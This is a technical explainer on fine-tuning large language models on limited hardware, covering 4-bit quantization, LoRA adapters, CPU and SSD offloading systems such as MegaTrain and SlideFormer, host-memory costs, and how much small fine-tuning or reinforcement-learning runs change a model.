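The paper also argues that quantization can help reinforcement learning. Rounding errors make the model's choices slightly more random, so it tries a wider range of answers and may find better ones. With the 32-billion-parameter model, 16-bit LoRA averaged 42.2% across four mathematics tests and NVFP4 alone averaged 41.4%. The score rose to 45.6% only when the researchers injected extra noise and reduced it over the course of training. Full fine-tuning scored 46.2%. The benefit here seems to come more from the added noise than from the rounding. Some of the tests have only a few dozen problems, so differences of two or three points may be chance.

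Verma tried to repeat the experiment on an H100, but the software for generating text expanded the NVFP4 weights to 16 bits on loading, which removed the memory saving and left the model at 64 gigabytes. *QeRL* ran on the same kind of chip with different software, so the obstacle is the software rather than the H100. Verma used NF4 instead and found no significant difference from 16-bit training on five mathematics tests with a 32-billion-parameter model. On the hardest test, NF4 averaged 52.5% over four runs and 16-bit training averaged 50.0%. An earlier comparison based on a single run had put 16-bit training 6.7 points ahead. The test has only 30 problems, so the margin of error for one run is about 18 points, and neither comparison can settle which format is better.

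Generating answers in 4 bits also helps if the finished model will run in 4 bits. *QATFactory* (2026) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The version that wrote its practice answers in the 4-bit NVFP4 format scored 50.8% across five mathematics tests. The version trained in 16 bits scored 52.1%, but fell to 48.1% after conversion to NVFP4. Each training step took 34 seconds with NVFP4 and 42 seconds with 16 bits.

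### Four-bit formats in pre-training

Developers now also use 4-bit numbers to speed up the pre-training of large models. QLoRA stores weights in 4 bits but does the arithmetic in 16. In 4-bit pre-training, the chip multiplies 4-bit numbers directly, which newer Nvidia GPUs can do much faster than 16-bit multiplication.

The runs have grown quickly. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. It stayed close to an 8-bit version throughout, with a small gap appearing late in training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens in the same format. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that Nvidia trained on 20 trillion tokens, with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them used for each token. Nvidia says this is the largest run of its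 kind that it knows of.

The last 16 of that model's 108 layers and several sensitive parts elsewhere stayed in higher precision than 4 bits. To estimate how much the 4-bit format increased error, Nvidia took copies of the model at three points in training, continued training each in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens and compared the errors. The 4-bit model's error was less than 0.4% higher on average. A full 16-bit run would have been a better comparison but extremely expensive.

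These formats do little for memory. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 while keeping the weights in 16 bits and their master copy, Adam's averages and the accumulated gradients in 32. The chip makes 4-bit versions of the numbers just before multiplying them. The stored numbers add up to 18 bytes per parameter, compared with 16 in ordinary training. Training ran about 20% faster, with the same number of operations. This kind of 4-bit training doesn't help a developer fit a large model on a small machine, which still requires frozen weights and adapters.

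### Adapters for mixture-of-experts models

The largest open models are mixture-of-experts models. Quantization suits them well because storage is their main burden. Verma's 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, but its 16-bit weights fill about 62 gigabytes.

The best place for the adapters is less obvious. Hu and colleagues put theirs only on the attention matrices, but in a mixture-of-experts model most of the parameters are in the experts. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the options on three models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. Each model learned two tasks, mathematics and sorting requests by intent. With a similar number of trainable parameters, adapters on the experts averaged 68.6%, compared with 61.7% for adapters on attention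 alone. The attention-only adapters also damaged the models' general knowledge more.

Giving every expert its own adapters could take a lot of memory, because a model may have hundreds of experts in each layer, but using a very low rank can keep the adapters a small fraction of the model. Li and colleagues got 68.5% with rank-1 adapters on each expert's weight matrices and 69.1% with rank 2, which doubled the number of trainable parameters. Thinking Machines divided the rank by the number of experts in use for each token, so a total rank of 16 with eight active experts would mean rank 2 for each expert.

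For the biggest models, the memory needed for the frozen weights remains the problem. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters would take about 570 gigabytes in NF4, which would require eight 80-gigabyte GPUs or five H200s before counting adapters or activations. The amount of computation would be modest, though. With 55 billion parameters in use per token, training adapters on 50 million tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, less than the 1.44 × 10^19 for the 72-billion-parameter model that fits on one GPU.

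## How does offloading replace GPUs with ordinary memory?

Adapters and 4-bit weights shrink the training state, whereas offloading keeps it at full size and moves it to cheaper hardware, either the ordinary memory of the computer that holds the GPU (host memory) or that computer's disk. The GPU then holds only the data it is working on, so a developer can train every weight of a large model on one GPU. Developers can also combine offloading with adapters when a model's frozen weights alone are too big for a GPU.

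A server with an H200 can hold 2 to 4 terabytes of host memory, compared with the GPU's own 141 gigabytes. Home computers also have a gap, and it is widening. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) notes that memory on Nvidia's top gaming cards grew from 24 gigabytes in 2020 to 32 in 2025, while a high-end PC can now take 256 gigabytes of host memory.

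The drawback is slow data transfer. The H200 reads its own memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, but data from host memory has to cross PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's processor and its expansion cards. Yuan and colleagues put the practical speed of fourth-generation PCIe at about 26 gigabytes per second, about 185 times slower. At that rate, copying the example model's 144 gigabytes of 16-bit weights takes five and a half seconds. Solid-state disks (SSDs) are slower still, at 5 to 14 gigabytes per second. An offloading system therefore has to move as little data as possible and keep the GPU busy during transfers.

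### Moving the optimizer first

The 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's two averages make up 12 of the usual 16 bytes per parameter, but Adam uses them only once per step, for about a dozen operations per weight, however much text the step contains. The forward and backward passes together perform six operations per weight for every token, or 60,000 per weight in a step of 10,000 tokens. An ordinary processor (CPU) is far too slow for the two passes but fast enough for Adam's update.

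*ZeRO-Offload* (2021) divided the work along these lines. The GPU runs both passes and sends the gradients to host memory, where the CPU updates the weights and sends new 16-bit copies back. This let one GPU train a model of more than 13 billion parameters, ten times the limit of the standard software. But the 16-bit weights still had to fit on the GPU. For 13 billion parameters they take 26 gigabytes, most of the 32 on a V100, a data-centre chip of the time. The example model's weights wouldn't fit even on an H200.

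Two months later, the developers moved the weights to host memory as well. DeepSpeed (2021), Microsoft's software library for large-scale training, could then train 40 billion parameters on one V100 with 1.5 terabytes of host memory. ZeRO-Infinity extended offloading to SSDs in the same year. Microsoft announced in *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed* that a single GPU could fine-tune models larger than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

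By 2021 a single GPU could work on very large models, but often slowly. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, tested ZeRO-Offload with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and found that the GPU was idle about a third of the time. Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2025), in *MLP-Offload*, measured much larger slowdowns with a 20-billion-parameter model. A training step took 0.4 seconds with everything in GPU memory, 3.7 seconds with the optimizer's data in host memory and 67 seconds with that data on an SSD.

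They also timed the parts of a training step for a 40-billion-parameter model on four H100s with an SSD. The forward pass took 0.6 seconds, and the optimizer's update took 213 of the step's 242 seconds, nearly all of it spent reading and writing the disk. The short forward pass suggests that each step processed little text, so the GPUs had almost no computation to do while the data moved.

### One training step in MegaTrain

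MegaTrain, which Yuan and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps all the training state in host memory and brings one layer at a time to the GPU. Each of the 80 layers in Qwen2.5-72B has about 880 million parameters. Its 16-bit weights take 1.8 gigabytes, and its weights, gradients and averages together take about 10.5. MegaTrain stores all the data for a layer in one continuous block, because a single large transfer is faster than hundreds of small ones. A training step goes like this:

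1. The system copies the weights of layer 1 into the first of two buffers on the GPU. While the GPU runs the text through layer 1, the weights of layer 2 travel to the second buffer. The GPU then moves on to layer 2, and the first buffer receives layer 3. This alternation is known as double buffering.
2. The GPU discards each layer's weights after using them. Every few layers, it saves the output as a checkpoint.
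3. After layer 80, the GPU calculates the error and turns to the last group of layers. It starts from that group's checkpoint, brings in the weights a second time and recomputes the activations.
4. The weights of the group arrive a third time, now in reverse order, and the GPU computes the gradients. It sends each layer's gradients to host memory as soon as they are ready and continues with the layer before.
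5. The CPU collects the gradients and applies Adam's update to the weights in host memory. It does much of this while the GPU is still working on earlier layers.

Every weight therefore travels to the GPU three times per step, and every gradient travels back once. For the example model, the GPU receives 432 gigabytes of weights and sends back 144 gigabytes of gradients. At 26 gigabytes per second, receiving the weights takes about 17 seconds, and the gradients can travel in the other direction over the link at the same time.

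Ordinary training software can't work this way because it keeps a record of the whole calculation, which works only if the weights stay in place until the backward pass ends. MegaTrain instead uses reusable layer templates and connects each one to whatever weights have just arrived.

The GPU memory that MegaTrain reserves for a model therefore depends on the size of a layer, not on the number of layers. In one test, Yuan and colleagues increased a model from 28 layers to 180, or from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters, and the reserved memory stayed at 3.83 gigabytes. The speed fell by 20%, from 284 to 227 trillion operations per second. Switching off double buffering in another test slowed training more, by 31%, from 266 to 183 trillion operations per second.

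### Why the transfers can cost almost no time

The time to transfer a layer depends on its size, while the time to compute it also grows with the amount of text in the step. With enough text, computing one layer takes longer than transferring the next, so the next layer is always ready before the GPU needs it.

Suppose a layer has P parameters, the step contains T tokens, the chip performs F operations per second and the link carries B bytes per second. Each parameter takes up 2 bytes, and the forward pass uses it for 2 operations per token:

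transfer time = 2 × P / B

computation time = 2 × P × T / F

The computation takes at least as long as the transfer when T ≥ F / B, where T is the number of tokens, F is operations per second and B is bytes transferred per second. The size of the layer cancels out, so the threshold is the same for small and large models. At 250 trillion operations and 26 billion bytes per second, it is about 9,600 tokens, or two to three texts of 4,096 tokens. By the activation formulas given earlier, that much text needs only about 15 gigabytes of GPU memory with a checkpoint at every layer.

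In this calculation, the forward pass is where it is hardest to keep the GPU computing long enough to overlap the transfers. The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic for the same weights, and its gradients leave the GPU while weights come in. For the example model, a step of 9,600 tokens requires about 22 seconds of computation, including recomputation, and 17 seconds of incoming transfers.

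The figure of 9,600 tokens combines numbers from two different machines. The speed of 250 trillion operations per second comes from the GH200, whose connection to host memory is much faster than PCIe, at up to 900 gigabytes per second counting both directions. On that machine, fewer than 600 tokens would be enough to break even. On an A100 with fourth-generation PCIe, MegaTrain ran at 114 to 128 trillion operations per second, which puts the break-even point at 4,400 to 4,900 tokens. An H100 running at half its peak speed with the same link would need about 19,000. None of these token counts is unusual for a training step, and a step in one of the GH200 tests with short texts contained about 163,000.

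Yang and Wen tested the theory with their system, SlideFormer. As predicted, the required amount of text barely changed between layers of 77 million and 878 million parameters. But the CPU's update took much longer than the transfers. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the GPU needed 170 milliseconds for the backward pass of a layer, while sending the gradients and updating the weights took 197. With 32 texts, the GPU needed 340 milliseconds and the other work took 220. The real break-even point on this machine was therefore around 20,000 tokens. Falling short of it wasted little GPU time, since the GPU was busy 93% of the time even with 16 texts.

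Mixture-of-experts models need far more text per step, because the system must transfer all the experts in a layer even though each token uses only a few. The break-even point rises in proportion to total parameters divided by active ones, so for Ergo, which uses a twentieth of its parameters for each token, it is about 192,000 tokens. Larger steps also mean fewer updates from the same amount of text. With 50 million tokens, the developer could update the weights about 5,200 times at 9,600 tokens per step but only about 260 times at 192,000.

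### How well MegaTrain works

The largest model that Yuan and colleagues trained on a single H200 GPU, with 1.5 terabytes of host memory, was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. At 12 bytes per parameter, 120 billion parameters need 1.44 terabytes, which is close to the machine's limit. In 2021, DeepSpeed's developers had reached 40 billion parameters with the same amount of host memory. GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the largest ordinary (dense) model that Yuan's team trained was Qwen2.5-72B.

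On a GH200, MegaTrain trained a 14-billion-parameter model 1.84 times as fast as DeepSpeed's offloading. On an A100, which has a slower link to CPU memory, it was 3.6 times as fast for a 7-billion-parameter model and 12 times as fast for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Yuan and colleagues also tested an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It trained the 14-billion-parameter model at 341 tokens per second, while DeepSpeed ran out of memory. At that speed, 50 million tokens would take about 41 hours. The 104 gigabytes of host memory they report for this run looks too low, because it comes to about 7 bytes per parameter and Adam's two 32-bit averages alone take 8. Either the run stored the averages in fewer bits, or the measurement left out some of the memory.

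Offloading shouldn't affect what a model learns, because it changes where the numbers are stored, not the arithmetic. In a test on mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.5% before training, 88.99% after training with MegaTrain and 88.91% after ordinary training. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 92.5% with MegaTrain and 92.4% with two other offloading systems. It was too large for ordinary training on the same GPU, so the test couldn't compare offloading with ordinary training at that size.

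Some offloading systems change the result of training. An early option in ZeRO-Offload let the GPU begin the next step with old weights while the CPU was still updating them. According to Maurya and colleagues, its developers later removed the option because it made models inconsistent.

### Rival systems

Yang and Wen published SlideFormer a month before MegaTrain, and it works in much the same way. It keeps the main copy of the weights in 32 bits and converts each layer to 16 bits just before sending it. It also moves the checkpoints to host memory, leaving more room on the GPU for text. Given enough host memory, it can fine-tune models of more than 123 billion parameters on one RTX 4090. It ran at 90% to 95% of the best speed the same card reached without offloading. Results were similar on an AMD gaming card, so the method doesn't depend on Nvidia's chips.

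*SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several GPUs in one machine. The paper reports that GPUs sharing host memory slow each other's data transfers. On one server, a GPU received data at 15.6 gigabytes per second when copying alone and at 8.7 when a second GPU was copying too. The system reduces this traffic by adding up the gradients on the GPUs and returning a single total. If the GPUs have fast connections to each other, it can also send each one only part of a layer and let them exchange the parts.

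Researchers used an offloading system to fine-tune all the weights of Qwen2.5-72B on a workstation with four RTX 4090s, which together performed 240 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the example run would take 25 hours, about as long as the estimate for one H200. On four H100s, the system sustained at least 1,800 trillion operations per second, or about 450 trillion per chip, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. The example run would then take a little over three hours. The 250 trillion assumed for the example may therefore be too cautious for newer software.

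Offloading can even be faster than ordinary training. At its best speed, SlideDP trained a 14-billion-parameter model on four H100s 11% faster than standard software that kept everything in GPU memory. Moving the training state out of GPU memory left room for 256 texts per GPU instead of 32, and larger batches use the chips more efficiently.

In the same tests, MegaTrain was slightly slower than DeepSpeed with a 32-billion-parameter model on eight A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. MegaTrain processed 5,396 tokens per second, DeepSpeed 5,478 and SlideDP 7,963. Yang and colleagues were testing competitors to their own system, and Yuan and colleagues had designed MegaTrain mainly for a single GPU. Even so, the large speed advantages in the MegaTrain paper probably depend a good deal on the machine and on how well the researchers set up the older software.

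The two teams also disagree about memory. Yang and colleagues measured about 15 bytes of host memory per parameter for SlideDP and 21 to 25 for the other offloading systems. At those rates, the example model needs 1.1 to 1.8 terabytes, compared with the theoretical minimum of 864 gigabytes.

### When host memory runs out

SSDs cost far less than host memory. Yuan and colleagues list SSDs at about 10 cents per gigabyte and host memory at 5 to 12 dollars. Estimates of how much SSDs slow training differ widely. In Maurya and colleagues' test, moving the optimizer's data from host memory to an SSD made each training step take 18 times as long. Yang and Wen found that SlideFormer lost only 30% to 50% of its speed when it moved the optimizer's data and the activations to SSDs, and that it used 60% to 80% less host memory. Using SSDs this way, a PC with 256 gigabytes of memory could fine-tune models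 of up to 90 billion parameters.

Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of text in a step. The example model's averages and 32-bit weights take up 864 gigabytes. Reading and writing them once takes between two and six minutes at typical SSD speeds, no matter how much text the step contains. The GPU has about three minutes of arithmetic to do during that time if the step contains 100,000 tokens, but less than ten seconds if it contains 5,000. Using several SSDs at once also helps, and Yang and Wen found that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of SSDs. They never put the weights that the GPU computes with on disk, because it needs them several times in each step.

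Speed also depends on the software. Ratel, an earlier system, was built to fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model on a gaming card with the help of SSDs. When Yuan and colleagues tried to reproduce its results on a GH200, it ran at 11 trillion operations per second, less than a twentieth of MegaTrain's speed. They suspected that the disk was slowing it down.

### Fine-tuning the largest open models

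The best open models have far more than 120 billion parameters, and fully fine-tuning them would require more host memory than a server can hold. At 12 bytes per parameter, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 needs 8 terabytes. A developer training adapters instead needs to store little more than the frozen weights.

KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes a system that does this with DeepSeek-V3. It keeps the experts in host memory instead of streaming them to the GPU, and the CPU does their calculations using the matrix instructions built into recent Intel server chips. The GPUs handle attention and the other parts that every token uses. Training adapters this way took about 70 gigabytes of GPU memory in total and 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes of host memory. Holding the whole model in GPU memory would have taken about 1,400 gigabytes.

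KVCache-AI, a group of developers that works on running large models on modest hardware, advertises the system for two to four RTX 4090s. But 70 gigabytes won't fit on two standard 24-gigabyte cards, so a developer would need at least three. The group's tests used two 4090s with 48 gigabytes each.

The system is slow. A step of 8,192 tokens took 203 seconds, or about 40 tokens per second, so 50 million tokens would take two weeks. The adapters raised DeepSeek-V3's score on multiple-choice questions about medicine in Africa from 58% to 79%. KVCache-AI notes that it mostly tested single datasets of at most 20,000 examples, and describes the results as evidence that the system works rather than as a general finding about fine-tuning.

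Two weeks may not be the limit. Sending DeepSeek-V3's 16-bit weights across a PCIe link three times would take about two and a half minutes, not much less than the CPU method's 203 seconds. But unlike the CPU's computing time, the transfer time doesn't increase with the amount of text in each step. With 20 times as much text, the CPU would need more than an hour per step, while a streaming system on a fast GPU would still need only about two and a half minutes, because DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion parameters per token and the arithmetic would take about as long as the transfers.

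At best, such a system could therefore process 50 million tokens in about 13 hours. It would need a data-centre GPU, because two buffers for DeepSeek-V3's layers take about 44 gigabytes. This is an estimate, because neither Yuan and colleagues nor the SlideDP team streamed a mixture-of-experts model larger than GPT-OSS-120B this way.

Since then, open models have grown. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers*, the system's manual, lists a January 2026 tutorial on fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If host memory rises in proportion to model size, fine-tuning K2.5 needs about 1.9 terabytes. According to a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi K3, K2.5's successor, that model has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts per layer, of which each token uses 16. K3 belongs to the same series as K3.1 Pro, the best open model in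 December 2026.

| Model | Parameters | Weights in 4 bits | Weights in 16 bits | Full fine-tuning, 12 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.04 TB | 0.14 TB | 0.9 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 0.3 TB | 1.3 TB | 8 TB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 0.5 TB | 2 TB | 12 TB |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 TB | 2.2 TB | 13 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 5.6 TB | 34 TB |

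A server with 2 to 4 terabytes of memory could hold K3 only in 4 bits. Moonshot released the weights in a 4-bit format, which would suit a method like QLoRA. However, KVCache-AI's instructions for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 require 16-bit weights, so a developer must first convert the released 8-bit version. The same requirement would make K3 too large for any ordinary server. Fine-tuning K3 on one machine would therefore require software that trains adapters directly on its 4-bit weights in host memory.

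### What host memory costs

Replacing GPUs with memory saves money only while memory is cheap. Yuan and colleagues list host memory at $5 to $12 per gigabyte, so 1.5 terabytes would cost about $8,000 to $18,000. Buyers in 2026 seem to have paid more.

The discussion about Kimi K3 began with a plan to run the model, not train it, on a machine with 1.5 terabytes of used memory. The person proposing it hadn't yet built the machine and estimated that the memory would cost 4,000 to 6,000 dollars. Others dismissed this as impossible. One wrote that a 32-gigabyte module of DDR5, the current type of server memory, cost at least 1,000 dollars, which makes about 50,000 dollars for 1.5 terabytes. Another had seen second-hand 128-gigabyte modules for about 2,000 dollars each, or 24,000 dollars in total. A third was paying 90 dollars each for 16-gigabyte modules of the older DDR4. At that price the memory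 would cost under 9,000 dollars, but it would take 96 modules, and a server has slots for a few dozen at most.

Forum posts are weak evidence for market prices, and the prices in these posts vary more than fivefold across memory types and ages. They do suggest that the price list in the MegaTrain paper was too low for someone buying new memory in 2026. At 31 dollars per gigabyte, new DDR5 would cost more than the 20 dollars per gigabyte that Yuan and colleagues list for a GPU's own memory. But buyers can't get GPU memory separately, and holding 1.5 terabytes would take eleven H200s.

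### Is the hardware floor falling or rising?

Offloading greatly reduces the number of GPUs needed to fine-tune a model of a given size. Full fine-tuning of the 72-billion-parameter example takes fifteen 80-gigabyte GPUs with the standard method, but with offloading it takes either one GPU in a server with about a terabyte of host memory or four gaming cards in a workstation.

The minimum memory needed to store or fine-tune the best open model is rising. Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but its weights take only twice the memory, about 1.4 terabytes compared with 0.7, because developers now release weights in fewer bits (4-bit for K3, 8-bit for DeepSeek-V3). Full fine-tuning doesn't benefit from this change, and its requirement has risen from 8 terabytes to 34. Higher memory prices further increase the cost of both.

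SSDs could weaken the link between model size and cost. At 10 cents per gigabyte, storing K3's 34 terabytes of training state would cost about 3,400 dollars. Reading and writing all of it once at 14 gigabytes per second would take 80 minutes. Training on 50 million tokens, at a million tokens per step, would take 50 steps, so reading and writing the training state alone would take nearly three days. Yuan and colleagues name SSDs as a way to bring trillion-parameter training to ordinary machines but leave it for future work.

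Adapting a larger model takes more host memory, and so more money, but the number of GPUs can stay at one or a few because most of the added data is stored in host memory. A developer who wants to adapt the best open model may have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on host memory, and may have to wait for software that can handle the model's 4-bit weights.

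## What can a small fine-tuning run change in a model?

Fitting a large model onto one GPU is useful only if the training can then change the model in the way the developer wants. Training adapters might teach a model less than full fine-tuning on the same text, and even full fine-tuning on 50 million tokens may not teach it to do much that it couldn't already do.

### Where adapters match full fine-tuning

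The best evidence in favour of adapters comes from Thinking Machines, which compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning, and tracked the error in the models' predictions. The best learning rate (which controls the size of each update) for adapters is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so the company tried a range of rates for every setting to make the comparison fair.

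With high-rank adapters, the error fell about as fast as with full fine-tuning. With low-rank adapters, it kept that pace at first but then slowed, and it slowed sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines concludes that an adapter's capacity is limited by its number of parameters. Past that limit the model still improves, but it needs more training for the same progress.

The article cites research in which neural networks stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, and it estimates that memorising typical training text takes at most about 1 bit per token. The example run's 50 million tokens would therefore take up to about 50 million bits to memorise. Rank-16 adapters for the 72-billion-parameter model hold about 210 million numbers, so they have room for roughly 420 million bits, about eight times as many.

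Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. In tests of 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, adapters scored as well as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. When a program marks a whole answer right or wrong, the model receives about one bit, however long the answer is. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the model received about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the 3 million parameters in the rank-1 adapters.

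Adapters fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size (the amount of text per update) grew, and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so most developers can avoid the problem. It may be harder to avoid with offloading, which works best with large batches.

### Where adapters fall short

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found a larger gap. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text, as in pre-training, or about 100 million tokens of questions and answers, which the model read several times. They then tested it on 164 Python problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems. These were the best scores:

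| Training data | Tokens in the data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 20 billion | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematical web pages | 14.7 billion | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Programming questions and answers | 73 million | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 103 million | 64.2% | 63.4% |

Full fine-tuning was clearly better than adapters with billions of tokens, which fits the capacity explanation. Rank-256 adapters for this model have about 640 million parameters, enough to store 1.3 billion bits, or about a fifteenth of the information 20 billion tokens could contain.

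When the training data was questions and answers, rank 256 was enough to catch up. Lower ranks did well in mathematics, where rank 64 reached 62.4%, but not in programming, where rank 64 reached 41.7% and rank 16 reached 35.8%. The capacity calculation doesn't predict the weak programming results, since rank-64 adapters had room for more than four times as many bits as the programming data contained. Poor settings probably weren't the cause, because the researchers tried many learning rates and put adapters on every weight matrix. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the mathematics problems, which are in English, were closer to the model's pre-training text than code was.

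Rank 16 could therefore be too low for the example run if the developer wants to teach the model something unfamiliar, but raising the rank takes more memory. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the adapters and their training state would need about 13 gigabytes at rank 64 and 54 gigabytes at rank 256. The 4-bit weights take another 37 gigabytes, so a rank-256 run would no longer fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

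Adapters also save less computation overall than per token if they need more updates. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a fixed level on a reasoning task. Rank-8 adapters took 1.56 times as many updates, which used up most of the one-third saving per token and left total computation at 95% of that for full fine-tuning. At rank 64, it was 85%. The paper reports one run per setting, so these ratios are approximate.

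### What fine-tuning damages

Training a model on a new subject can worsen its performance on what it had already learned. After Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and school science, while the model trained with rank-64 adapters averaged 50.9%. After mathematics training, the scores for full fine-tuning and rank-256 adapters differed by less than one percentage point.

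Verma found that in reinforcement learning, adapters moved a model's weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. The adapters also didn't change the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, whereas full fine-tuning did. Verma considers those layers important for the model's ability to switch into a step-by-step thinking mode.

Smaller changes aren't always safer. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that the two methods changed the weights differently, even in models that had learned a task equally well. The researchers broke each weight matrix into directions, ranked by how strongly each affects the output. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions, while LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals. The paper calls these new directions intruder dimensions.

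The researchers tested whether these directions caused forgetting by weakening them after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, they reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. The model recovered a third of what it had lost on general text, while its mathematics accuracy fell by only 0.1%.

Intruder dimensions also build up over repeated training. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on six tasks in a row and merged the adapter into the weights after each one. The model lost earlier skills faster than it did with full fine-tuning. A series of adapter runs is therefore a poor substitute for one long run, at least if the developer merges each adapter into the model. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids the problem.

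### Adapters on the largest open models

Most of these comparisons used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest adapter run with published results is probably one on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes 12 hours of reinforcement learning on 64 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, using rank-32 adapters. The software that wrote the practice answers used K3's released 4-bit weights, while the training software worked in 16 bits. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 13 out of 30 to 23, and was still rising when the run ended.

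LMSYS's result shows that adapters work at this scale, but LMSYS reported no full fine-tuning run, so we can't tell from it whether adapters match full fine-tuning. The side effects of adapters can be small, at least on smaller mixture-of-experts models. Li and colleagues used rank-1 adapters on each expert's weight matrices and measured a gain of 0.8 points on a general-knowledge test and a loss of 1.4 points on an instruction-following test.

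*SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reflect on their mistakes, compared rank-128 adapters with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, and the adapters reached 97.8% of that score with about a third of the GPU memory. The 1.6-point difference is about half a problem on the 30-problem test.

A developer, then, probably loses little by using adapters for reinforcement learning, or for training a model to imitate a modest set of examples if the rank is high enough. Full fine-tuning is better for runs with billions of tokens, though these are no longer small.

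### Bringing out abilities a model already has

The usual view is that fine-tuning mostly brings out, or elicits, abilities that a model acquired in pre-training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe it as generally accepted that fine-tuning usually adjusts general abilities without greatly increasing them. They cite studies of models' internal workings, which found that fine-tuning had strengthened existing mechanisms and rarely created new ones. But they also note that scores on narrow tasks can rise greatly.

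The Kimi K3 run consisted of 60 updates with 64 answers each, or 3,840 answers. At about one bit per answer, the scores gave the model less than 500 bytes of information, roughly a short paragraph of text. That is too little to contain the mathematics for ten more competition problems, so most of that mathematics must have been in the model already. Part of the gain may have come from shorter answers, because LMSYS counted any solution longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong.

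Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of tries has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 tries. If reinforcement learning raises its single-try success rate from 2% to 60%, the model becomes much more reliable, but it could already find the solution before that training.

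This pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the untrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 tries. Training had made the model more likely to repeat its successful methods and less likely to try unusual ones.

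Some of the untrained models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve on a school mathematics test. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23.

Reinforcement learning has trouble extending a model's abilities because it relies on differences in score between answers. If a model tries a problem beyond its current abilities 16 times and fails every time, all the answers get the same score, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

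Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got past this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher. They measured the share of problems that 7- and 8-billion-parameter models could solve within 256 tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that share by 0.5 percentage points on average. In their method, the model first trained on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then went through reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the share was 9.8 points higher than before training.

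This is evidence against the strongest form of the elicitation view, but the limit of 256 tries is arbitrary, and the untrained models might have solved some of the extra problems with more tries. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one, so a small run can add something new if it draws on someone else's model or expertise.

### How small runs raise narrow scores

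Bringing out an existing ability can still be valuable. A model that finds a solution once in 128 tries is useful only to someone who can check all 128 answers. Checking is easy when the answers are computer programs with automatic tests, but much harder when they are medical recommendations. For many users, a model that is usually right on the first try is therefore much more useful.

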